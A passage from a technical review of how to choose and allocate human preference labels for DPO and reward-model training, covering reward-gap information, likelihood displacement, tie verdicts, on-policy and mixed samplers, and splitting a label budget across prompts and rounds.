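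Repeated runs support the fine-tuning result more than the reward-model result. Over five runs, the average fine-tuning gains were 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. Their average reward-model gains were 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random pairs.

### Do the different aims explain the results?

A calculation for the first step of DPO shows why large gaps might help. Training starts from the reference policy, where the reward gap implied by the policy is zero for every pair. Each label therefore gets the same weight at first, however unequal the answers are. Suppose a step moves a small, fixed amount of probability from the losing answer to the winning one. If g is the true gap, average reward rises in proportion to g when the label is right and falls by as much when it is wrong. The expected gain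 is proportional to

g(2p − 1)

where p is the chance that the better answer wins. The table compares this gain with the Fisher information in the earlier example, which had one feature with a weight of 1.

| Reward gap | Information in one label | Expected gain from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 2.4 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 4.9 |

Information peaks at a gap of 2.4, but the expected gain keeps growing as the gap widens. This describes only early training, and a real training step also changes the probabilities of other answers. A developer who trains to the optimum on plenty of labels should care more about information, as in Han and colleagues' criterion.

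DeltaQwen fits this explanation well. It gave the largest fine-tuning gain and by far the smallest reward-model gain. Its pairs always come from the same two models, so they give DPO a consistent direction but expose a reward model to only a few of the ways answers can differ. InfoMax had nearly the opposite pattern, tying for last on fine-tuning but coming fourth of nine on RewardBench 2. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers but paired them with others almost as good, and it did worse than random selection on both tests.

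The results also depend on the training method. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO with different loss functions.

| Training method | Gain with random pairs | Gain with DRTS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.081 |
| IPO | 0.123 | 0.158 | 0.035 |
| SimPO | 0.166 | 0.181 | 0.015 |

The difference for SimPO is no larger than the standard deviation of its gain across repeated runs, so much of the advantage of large gaps seems specific to DPO.

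The reward-model results fit the information formula less well. The formula favours moderate gaps, but MaxMin, DRTS and DeltaUCB had the three highest scores on RewardBench 2 in the main run. This may be because the judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, whereas the formula assumes random errors. The pool of answers probably matters too. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, where the largest-gap rule lost, all ten answers to a prompt came from one model. No experiment compares all three recommendations, because Melikidze and colleagues did not test the D-optimal rule or the greedy rule of Zhao and Jun.

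Getting every preference right doesn't guarantee a better policy, either. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained with it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a policy trained with DPO can rank a pair correctly while making both answers less likely.

### How similar pairs can harm DPO

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. If both fall but the rejected answer's falls further, the loss still improves, and the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

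In one experiment, training a 1-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The cause lies in how a language model picks its next word. It summarises the text so far as a vector and scores each word by multiplying that vector with the word's own vector. If the word vectors stay fixed, a DPO step moves the summary vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Whatever the two words share, such as their negative meaning, largely cancels out. Here is a made-up example, in which the first coordinate runs from negative to positive and the second from emphatic to plain:

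| Word | Vector | Score change per step | Probability before | After five equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.2) | −0.06 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Never | (−1.2, −0.5) | −0.59 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Yes | (1, 0.2) | +0.34 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

"No" is now 85 times as likely as "Never", up from 6 times, so the model has learned the preference. But it usually answers "Yes", because "Never" is slightly more negative than "No", and moving away from "Never" means moving towards positive answers.

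For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal vectors. They summed the vectors along each answer, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. They then trained on 512 UltraFeedback pairs from each of five score levels. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this effect, so comparing the wording is not a substitute for the score.

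Razin and colleagues ran a safety experiment that resembles the situation of a developer with a narrow policy. They took models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request, and used DPO to favour refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a small Gemma model. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, the refusal rate rose instead. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more.

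A developer who filters this way after labelling throws away at least 85% of the labels. Filtering first would be cheaper. The score depends on which answer wins, which isn't known before labelling, so the developer would have to calculate it for both outcomes and keep only pairs that score low on both.

Later work has looked for ways to use close pairs safely. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score gap and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. DPO did worse as the gaps shrank. They got better results by using DPO only for pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 and training the model to imitate the preferred answer in the rest than by using DPO on everything. Imitation avoids displacement because it directly raises the probability of the preferred answer. But if two answers are almost equally good, imitating either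 should work nearly as well, so there may be no need to pay someone to choose.

Pang and colleagues sorted pairs by score, so their close pairs are near-ties, and some of these may contain two very different answers. Razin and colleagues' similarity score relates more to near-duplicates. Their results therefore don't show that DPO should avoid near-ties that involve a real trade-off.

Other researchers change the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected answer, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with penalties chosen to resist displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may carry useful information even when losses like DPO's handle them badly.

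### How people judge close pairs

People are less consistent about close pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days. They chose the same answer in 74% of the pairs where they had first rated one answer "much better" and 59% of those where they had rated one "slightly better". With only 46 and 29 pairs in the two groups, the difference could be partly due to chance. The researchers trained and tested their model only on the "much better" pairs.

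That may discard useful labels. If every pair in a group had the same win probability p, two verdicts on the same pair would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The repeat rates then correspond to win probabilities of about 85% and 71%, or reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.9. A "slightly better" pair would have a win probability well above 50%, so a reward model could learn a good deal from it.

Raters also disagree with each other more when the answers are close. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared six systems that write long research answers, several of them similar in quality. Agreement rose substantially when the analysis included only three systems that clearly differed in quality. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters who went back and forth between two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree with others. If this rereading takes extra time, labels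 on close pairs also cost more.

Raters sometimes disagree because their preferences differ, not because of random error. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters compared outputs from models that reason at length with outputs from models that don't, and they agreed barely more often than chance. But one rater preferred the reasoning models 70–80% of the time on most qualities, while another tended to prefer the other models. They seemed to weigh the qualities differently. A pair can therefore look like a near-tie on average even though each person has a clear preference. More labels would measure that average more precisely, but a single reward would still describe none of these people well.

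### What a "tie" verdict adds

One response to close pairs is to let people call them a tie. Glenn and David added this option to the Thurstone model in 1960, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), and Rao and Kupper did the same for the Bradley-Terry model in 1967. In Rao and Kupper's version, with reward gap g and threshold α,

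P(A wins) = σ(g − α) and P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 verdicts, or 18%, were ties, even though the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. If people call two equally good answers a tie 18% of the time, α is about 0.36.

With that threshold, a short calculation shows that one label on an exactly tied pair provides 0.285 of information about the gap if ties are allowed, compared with 0.25 for a forced choice. At a gap of 2.4, allowing ties raises the information by about a third, from 0.076 to 0.103, because a tie there is unexpected and suggests a smaller gap. The tie option is therefore worth having, but it can't make near-duplicates useful to compare, because their feature differences are still tiny.

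Ties may be more useful for training the policy. Forcing people to choose between equally good answers makes DPO favour one arbitrarily. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds the Rao–Kupper model and a similar one by Davidson into DPO, so that a tie label draws the implied reward gap between the two answers towards zero. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits for reward learning too, but its experiments included no ties labelled by humans.

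Raters also vary widely in how often they call ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgments of aesthetics, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and raters who called more ties agreed less with the consensus. A developer who lets raters call ties should probably estimate a separate tie threshold for each rater.

### When every candidate is a near-duplicate

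Now suppose a policy has narrowed so far that all the answers to a prompt are near-duplicates. The rules then behave quite differently:

| Rule | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | The pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, starting with exact copies |
| Greedy rule of Zhao and Jun | The pairs whose small differences leave the most doubt about which answer is better |
| D-optimal rule | The pairs that differ most in the least-known directions, since p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for all of them |
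| DRTS | Almost random pairs |
| DeltaUCB | The answers whose own rewards are most uncertain, even if they are identical |

DRTS becomes almost random because near-duplicates have nearly the same bounds, so chance determines which answer gets the highest or lowest draw. DeltaUCB adds the uncertainties of the two rewards as if they were unrelated. But the ensemble's members may disagree about how good an answer is, even though each gives an exact copy the same reward as the original. Asghari and colleagues avoided this mistake by measuring disagreement about the pair itself.

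The greedy and D-optimal rules make sensible choices, but each label still provides little information when the responses are similar. If all the feature differences shrink to a tenth of their size, settling every preference takes about 100 times as many labels. These rules only rank the available pairs, so a developer also needs a cutoff for skipping prompts whose best pair would provide too little information.

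Melikidze and colleagues tested something similar by limiting the pool to the 15 largest of their 30 models, whose answers were more uniformly good. This cut the fine-tuning gain with DRTS from 0.112 to 0.017, less than the 0.046 from random pairs drawn from the full pool. A pool of only ten models, the five largest and the five smallest, gave a gain of 0.090.

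## Where should the candidate answers come from once the model repeats itself?

A selection rule chooses among answers already generated. When all 16 answers to a prompt give the same advice in different words, even the best rule can only find the least similar pair. The developer then has to widen the pool by sampling more answers, sampling them differently or taking them from another source.

Generating an answer takes computing time but no human time, so an obvious first step is to draw many answers and discard the duplicates. If a model gives its usual answer 98% of the time, the chance of seeing anything else is 4% with two draws, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. Very rare answers take far more draws. An answer with a probability of 0.0001 needs about 6,900 for a 50% chance of appearing.

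Another easy option is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model departs from the most likely next token. This adds mistakes along with variety. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1, a model picks the right token 99.9% of the time and otherwise makes a slip. Then 18% of its 200-token answers contain a slip. At a temperature of 1.3, 63% do. People could judge many of the resulting pairs at a glance, but their judgments would mostly teach the model to avoid slips.

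The developer can also sample from a policy from before the outputs narrowed, such as an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) or the reference policy. In the earlier example of three answers with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, training at β = 0.1 raised the best answer's probability from 20% to 99%, so sampling from the policy before training would produce the other two answers 80% of the time instead of about 1%.

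| Source of the two answers | Chance that they match | Average information per label |
|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the current policy | 98% | 0.0012 |
| Two draws from the current policy at temperature 2 | 82% | 0.013 |
| Two draws from the current policy, matching pairs discarded | 0 | 0.060 |
| Two draws from the reference policy | 38% | 0.064 |
| One draw from each policy | 20% | 0.12 |

Drawing one answer from each policy works best because the current policy supplies the best answer and the reference policy usually supplies a different one. Their rewards are also close enough that the better answer never wins more than 73% of the time, so the outcome of a comparison is uncertain. If the reference policy were much worse, the outcomes would be predictable. The reference policy may also have little variety itself. Olmo's Think model lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning,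 so sampling from the model as it was at the start of preference training would have recovered little.

### The case for on-policy pairs

The table describes a single batch of labels. Over several rounds, on-policy pairs have an advantage that the table doesn't show, which Kim and colleagues call the coverage improvement principle. Let C be the smallest number such that, in every direction, the features of the target policy's answers vary at most C times as much as those of the sampled answers. A large C means poor coverage, because the sampled answers hardly vary in some direction that matters for the target.

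After a round of n labels, the squared error in the learned weights is at most proportional to C/n. A smaller error brings the policy closer to the target, which lowers C for the next round, so the next labels are more informative and reduce the error further. If every pair comes from the starting policy, C stays the same.

Kim and colleagues prove that such an offline learner needs, in the worst case, a number of labels of order

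C/ε²

to reduce the error to ε. On-policy DPO needs a number of order

max(R²/ε², C × ln(R/ε))

where R limits the size of the weights and both formulas leave out constants and some logarithmic factors. The cost of poor coverage therefore grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The total still contains a 1/ε² term, because labels are noisy however well the developer chooses the answers.

With C = 1,000 and R = 5, the formulas give 100,000 labels offline and about 3,900 on-policy for an error of 0.1. For an error of 0.01, they give 10 million and 250,000. The saving stays at a factor of 40, or C/R², for even smaller errors. Both methods also need on the order of C labels to start with, because a policy that almost never produces the right kind of answer can't learn about it from its own samples.

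In the experiments, reward models supplied the labels. One task used a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In each of five rounds, the model trained with on-policy DPO generated two new summaries per post for labelling. The comparison model made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, the on-policy model kept improving, while the comparison model levelled off early and got worse after its first pass.

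The other experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general requests. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4% over three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data.

These experiments gave the on-policy method an advantage, because it received new labels in every round. In the summary task, it ended up with five times as many labels as the other method. The results show that collecting new labels is better than reusing old ones, but not how the two methods would compare with the same number of labels.

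### When the target policy is narrow too

The label counts above leave out a factor of 1/λ, where λ is the assumed minimum variance of the target's features in any direction. In the three-answer example, the variance under the optimal policy is 0.0026 at β = 0.1 and 0.000017 at β = 0.05, so halving β makes the required batch about 150 times larger. Kim and colleagues used these two values of β in their experiments, where DPO worked well, so the guarantee may greatly overstate the batch size needed. Still, it offers little support for on-policy sampling when the policy repeats itself most.

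To remove the assumption, they propose a preferential G-optimal sampler, which adds answers from a fixed design. It works as follows:

1. For each prompt, find the distribution over answers that makes the largest standardised distance between any answer and the average answer as small as possible. Standardised means relative to how much the answers vary in that direction.
2. Measure each answer's features from that average, and compute a G-optimal design over all prompts and answers together. Keep only the share that this design gives to each prompt.
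3. Run two rounds of DPO, drawing answers in each round from an equal mixture of the current policy and the fixed design.

If each of three answers has its own parameter, the squared standardised distance of an answer with probability p is 1/p − 1. This is 99 for an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time, but 2 for every answer if the design gives each a one-third share. The design therefore uses equal shares, however narrow the policy is.

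The design half of the first batch keeps the learner from being badly wrong about any answer, so the policy after that round covers the target well. On-policy draws in the second round then reduce the errors that matter for the target. Each round needs on the order of dR²/ε² labels, where d is the number of features, and neither C nor λ appears in the formula. One reason is that this guarantee uses a different measure of error, which weights each direction by how much the target policy's answers vary in it.

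The sampler would be hard to use with text. It has to solve a separate design problem for each prompt over all possible answers, but a developer can only list answers that some model has generated. Even if the list were complete, the answers with the most extreme features might be gibberish, which nobody needs to compare with a sensible answer. Kim and colleagues did not test the sampler in their experiments.

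### Pushing the two draws apart

A less demanding approach is to draw one answer from a version of the current policy altered to favour answers with high estimated rewards, and the other from a version altered to favour answers with low ones. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) showed why this can speed up DPO.

A DPO update responds to the error in a pair's predicted win probability. For a small error in the reward gap, the error in the win probability is about p(1 − p) times as large. The same mistake about rewards therefore produces a weaker correction when one answer is clearly better. Sampling each pair in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)) makes up for this. With a reward gap of g,

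1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)

Pairs chosen uniformly at random supply the 2. The other two terms come from pairs in which one answer is drawn with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r), where r is the answer's reward. With the right step size, this mixture cancels the part of the error that would otherwise shrink by only a constant factor at each update, so the new error is roughly the square of the previous one.

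Shi and colleagues prove limits on the error in any reward gap after T updates, assuming that each answer has its own parameter and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. One mixed sampler uses the true rewards. The other replaces them with β log(π/π_ref), the reward implied by the current policy π, so a developer could use that sampler in practice.

| Updates | Uniform sampler: 0.588^T | Mixed, true rewards: 0.5^(2^T − 1) | Mixed, implied rewards: 0.611^(2^T − 1) |
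|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00003 | 0.0006 |

They also give an example with three answers in which uniform sampling can at best shrink the error by a constant factor per update. The mixed sampler's advantage is surprisingly large, given that it chooses a pair with a gap of 1 only 27% more often than a tied pair.

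However, the rates are per update, not per label. They assume exact gradients, which would require the developer to know the true win probability of every pair. With noisy gradients, the mixed samplers are only guaranteed to bring the typical error within 14 times the noise level, provided the noise is small to begin with. For a developer with 10,000 labels, noise is likely to matter more than the number of updates.

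For language models, Shi and colleagues replaced the uniform draws with draws from the current policy and built the altered policies by combining the current and reference policies' token scores. They trained for three rounds on two sets of prompts. A reward model labelled the pairs and also judged the trained models' answers against the reference model's.

| Source of the training pairs | Win rate, Safe-RLHF | Win rate, Iterative-Prompt |
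|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the reference policy | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Two draws from the current policy | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| One draw from each | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from the current policy's answers. The mixed sampler adds 2.4 percentage points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on Iterative-Prompt, where its results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three runs.

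*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar sampler, with a theory that allows answers to share parameters. Half of its pairs are ordinary on-policy pairs. Each remaining pair has one answer from a policy slightly further from the reference than the current one and one from a policy slightly closer. Feng and colleagues show that this sampling scheme makes a DPO update point approximately in the direction that most improves the true training objective. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, again with a reward model as the labeler. The objective in the table is the average reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, so higher is better.

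| Source of the training pairs | Relative cost of generating a pair | Objective, labels collected in large batches | Objective, labels collected at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the current policy | 2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 draws, by implied reward | 8 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One draw from the current policy, one from the reference | 2 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | 3 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

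PILAF came first in both settings, and in the large-batch setting it reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. Pairing answers from the current policy with answers from the reference model came second in one setting and last in the other. That method also used a modified loss, so the choice of answers may not be the only cause of its rankings.

Neither sampler restores much variety to a policy that has already narrowed. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, the two answers would still match in 98% of PILAF's altered pairs and 88% of Shi and colleagues'. PILAF changes the relative odds of two answers by a factor of exp(g), but training has already changed them by a factor of exp(g/β), which is far larger when β is small.

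### Looking for uncertain answers

A developer can look for answers whose rewards are still uncertain, instead of altering the policy by a fixed rule. The standard method is optimism, or acting as if uncertain rewards were as high as the data allow. In preference training, the developer chooses rewards that both fit the labels and give the training objective a high value, then samples answers from the policy that would be best if those rewards were correct.

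Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found a flaw in how existing exploration methods pair answers. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so these methods measure each answer's reward against the average reward of a fixed baseline policy. They favour answers whose advantage over the baseline is uncertain, but comparing two such answers does little to settle how either compares with the baseline.

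Suppose A has a reward of 1 while B and C have rewards of 0, the reference policy gives all three equally often, and the baseline policy mostly gives A. There is a 4 in 9 chance that the first pair doesn't include A. If it doesn't, the optimistic fit rates B or C far above A. With β = 0.1 and a maximum reward of 1, the next policy then has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing A on each draw, so people compare B with C again and again and learn nothing about A. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 short of the best possible objective for about 11,000 comparisons, which is more than the budget of 10,000 labels.

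Some methods compare an optimistic answer with one from the reference policy instead. This can fail when the reference policy is poor. Suppose it gives each of two good answers, with rewards of 10 and 8, only once in 10,000 draws, and otherwise gives an answer with a reward of 0. Both good answers beat the usual one more than 99.9% of the time, so the labels can't show which is better. Li and Yan prove that this can delay learning for 10,000 comparisons, though the loss they guarantee is small, a shortfall of at least 0.01 with a probability of at least 1 in 64.

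One remedy is to compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and to use the latest policy as the baseline for the next fit. The current policy favours answers that are uncertain relative to the previous policy, so each comparison addresses that uncertainty directly. The previous round's policy also improves over time, which keeps the current policy from winning too many comparisons easily.

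For this method, the total regret after T rounds, measured by the training objective, grows as

T^((β + 1)/(β + 2))

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.52, so 100 times as many rounds reduce the average shortfall per round about ninefold. Earlier methods' bounds had a slightly better exponent, 0.5, but grew exponentially with the maximum reward divided by β. Li and Yan's bound grows only polynomially with the maximum reward and the number of answers. Even polynomial growth is too much for free text, which has an astronomical number of possible answers, and the proof covers only a single prompt. For text, the general lesson is still to compare an answer that seems worth testing with the one the model would otherwise have given.

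Optimism may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that uses the estimated preferences as they are and compares a response sampled from the current policy with one sampled from the reference policy. Its regret grows only as log T. The KL penalty makes this possible by keeping every candidate policy's probabilities within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy's, when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reference policy therefore gives every relevant answer some chance of appearing.

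The same factor of exp(1/β) multiplies the regret bound in their main theorem. It is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the bound is compatible with Li and Yan's examples, in which learning stalls for an exponentially long time before succeeding.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves an even faster rate for an easier goal. If the developer only needs a reward model that identifies the best answer, the number of comparisons needed between answers drawn from the reference policy grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the expected loss from picking the wrong one. The proof assumes that the best answer always leads by a fixed margin, which rules out near-ties at the top. Kang also points out that KL-regularised training only changes the probabilities of answers that the reference policy can already produce.

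### Borrowing answers from other models

Other models can supply answers that the current policy would almost never produce. The 30-model pool in ActiveUltraFeedback is an extreme case. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such answers are better for DPO than a model's own. The other models' answers were those already in UltraFeedback, and one preference model labeled all the pairs. The table shows the change in length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate, in percentage points, after one round of training.

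| Model being trained | Trained on UltraFeedback's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on UltraFeedback's answers | +3.0 | +12.5 |

Zephyr benefited most from other models' answers at first and from its own answers later. Using them in that order took it from 8% to 33%, while two rounds on its own answers took it to only 19%.

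To find out why, Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points when used in the first round, about as much as Zephyr's own answers did, and by 8.6 points when used after a round on UltraFeedback's answers. They conclude that a model needs varied answers early in training and high-quality answers later.

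This advice is awkward for a developer whose policy has narrowed, because narrowing tends to come late, when poor answers are least useful. Higher-quality outside answers avoid that problem, but they can still be a bad match for the model. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO learns almost nothing from a preferred answer that the reference policy would practically never give, because the answer's implied reward becomes so large that the gradient vanishes. But every implied reward is zero when DPO starts, so the first update has full strength. At β = 0.1, even a millionfold increase in the preferred answer's probability adds only 1.4 to its implied reward, which leaves the update at about 40% of its initial strength if the rejected answer's probability hasn't changed.

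The KL penalty is a more serious obstacle. If an outside answer is 10²⁰ times less likely than the model's usual answer under the reference policy, then at β = 0.1 its reward must be 4.6 higher for the optimal policy to give the two equally often. With a reward gap that large, people would prefer the outside answer 99% of the time. Labels on such answers are useful mainly for learning about features they share with answers the model might give.

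Relying only on the model's own (on-policy) answers also has drawbacks. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that too much on-policy data can make training unstable and sharply reduce performance. This approach also requires labelers to be available throughout training. As a compromise, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of on-policy pairs before training starts or resumes and mixing it with existing data.

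Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the model's own answers with the outside ones on each prompt, then training on whichever source wins more often. This test correctly predicted the better source for each model's first round, when Llama-3's own answers won 62% of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. Zephyr's answers then won 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback's still led to a larger improvement, 8.5 points against 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of Zephyr's own training answers.

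The test measures only which answers are better. A narrow policy could win most comparisons and still produce pairs of near-duplicates, so the developer should also check how much the policy's answers differ in meaning. A few hundred comparisons are enough to estimate the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. They need not be an extra expense, because the developer can also train on them. Each is a labelled pair with one answer from the model and one from outside.

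## How should a fixed number of labels be divided among prompts and training rounds?

A developer with 10,000 labels may have 50,000 prompts, and the policy's responses will have become much more similar on some prompts than on others. Where the responses are similar, each label provides little information. The developer could assign more labels to those prompts, because it takes more of them to learn the same amount, or assign none, because each label would provide more information elsewhere. The right choice depends on how serious a mistake on those prompts would be.

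### The square-root rule

Suppose the prompts fall into groups, and group k contributes an error of a_k/n_k after n_k labels. One more label in that group lowers the error by about a_k/n_k². If this saving is larger in one group than in another, moving a label to the first group reduces the total error. The best split therefore makes the saving the same in every group, which gives

n_k ∝ √a_k, where a_k = importance / information per label

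Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper on sampling. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) derives a version for survey questions whose responses differ in cost. It divides a_k by that cost before taking the square root. If the pairs in one group take four times as long to judge, that group gets half as many labels.

Suppose 1,100 labels must be divided between two groups of prompts. The policy still gives varied answers to the first group, but its answers to the second have become similar, and each label there provides a hundredth as much information.

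| Case | Group | Importance | Information per label | a_k | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal importance | Varied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| | Narrowed | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Narrowed group matters less | Varied | 1 | 1 | 1 | 550 |
| | Narrowed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 550 |

In the first case, splitting the labels equally would leave 67% more error than the best split. Splitting them in proportion to a_k, which would give the narrowed group 1,089 labels, would leave the same error as the equal split.

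Both cases can describe the same prompts, so whether converged prompts should get more labels depends on the developer's objective. Suppose narrowing has shrunk every feature difference to a tenth of its size, cutting the information to a hundredth. A developer who wants to predict the preferred answer in every pair still needs the weights as precisely as before, because the reward gaps and the errors in them have shrunk together. The narrowed group therefore keeps its importance and gets 1,000 labels. A developer who instead cares about the quality of the policy loses little by choosing the worse of two similar answers. The squared error in a reward gap is a hundredth of what it was, so the split is even.

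The rule assumes that labels in one group provide no information about preferences in the other. If people weigh clarity and warmth the same way in both groups, all 1,100 labels should go to the varied prompts. That would provide 1,100 units of information about the shared weights, compared with 110 from the split of 100 and 1,000. Real groups of prompts share some preferences but not all, so labeling the narrowed prompts is justified only for learning preferences specific to them.

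The best split can also depend on what the labels are for. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) considers labels that help a developer decide on a model update. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimated effect, but it can give too few labels to the prompts that most limit the decision.

The developer has to estimate a_k, but moderate errors do little harm. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* proves that misjudging every a_k by up to a factor of 2 raises the total error by at most 12.5%. With factors of up to 10, the error could triple. The gains can be small. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), using automatic scores to set the split reduced the mean squared error by only 3% and 7% in two tests on preference data. In another case, the rule gave too few labels to a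 group that still contributed a lot of uncertainty, so setting a minimum for every group is a sensible precaution.

A small first batch in each group can show whether an uneven split is worthwhile. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on human preference evaluation, recommends concentrating labels when a few prompt types hold 1.5 to 2 times their share of the signal, such as a fifth of the types holding 30–40% of it. It also finds that when the signal could lie anywhere, no adaptive split improves on a proportional one by more than a constant factor.

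### Early rounds or late ones

This approach is harder to apply to training rounds, because the labels from one round change the answers in the next. Early labels compare answers from a more varied policy, and improving the policy sooner produces better answers for later comparisons. But some answers that matter for the final policy appear only in later rounds. The two-round sampler described earlier needs about as many labels in its second round as in its first.

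Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, compared labelling schedules. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO for three rounds, drawing eight answers to each prompt. In each round, they kept the pair of answers for each prompt with the smallest reward gap implied by the policy, then used a reward model, PairRM, to label the half of the prompts with the smallest gaps. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

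| Prompts in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Win rate, judged by PairRM | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| 10,000, 10,000, 10,000 | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| 15,000, 10,000, 5,000 | 19.41% | 13.49% |

Yang and colleagues recommend using more of the labels in the early rounds, but only one of the two judges rates this above an even split. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly one percentage point. The results are weak evidence against saving most of the labels for the end, and they don't establish whether an early-heavy or an even split is better.

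Their evidence on which pairs to label is stronger. In a single round, training on pairs with small implied gaps worked better than training on random pairs, and training on pairs with large gaps worked worst. Over three rounds, the model trained on small-gap pairs kept improving, while the model trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

This need not contradict the advantage of large gaps in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, because an implied gap measures what the policy has learned. Even among pairs with large implied gaps, the policy agreed with PairRM only 61–63% of the time, compared with 54–55% for small ones. A pair can therefore have a small implied gap because the policy hasn't yet learned to rank it, even if one answer is clearly better. The gap can also be small because the answers are nearly identical, so the rule becomes less reliable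 as the policy's outputs converge.

Later results qualify this work more than they confirm it. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method that chooses prompts by the entropy of the policy's answers and then takes the pairs with the largest implied gaps. They found no consistent advantage over random selection. Large gaps also did worst for Yang and colleagues, so this result isn't evidence against choosing small ones. An even split across rounds is a reasonable default. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use six equal rounds of 300 labels in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*. *CERO* (2026) adjusts spending from round to round under a fixed total, but it budgets sampled answers in reinforcement learning, not human labels.

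### Choosing prompts by uncertainty

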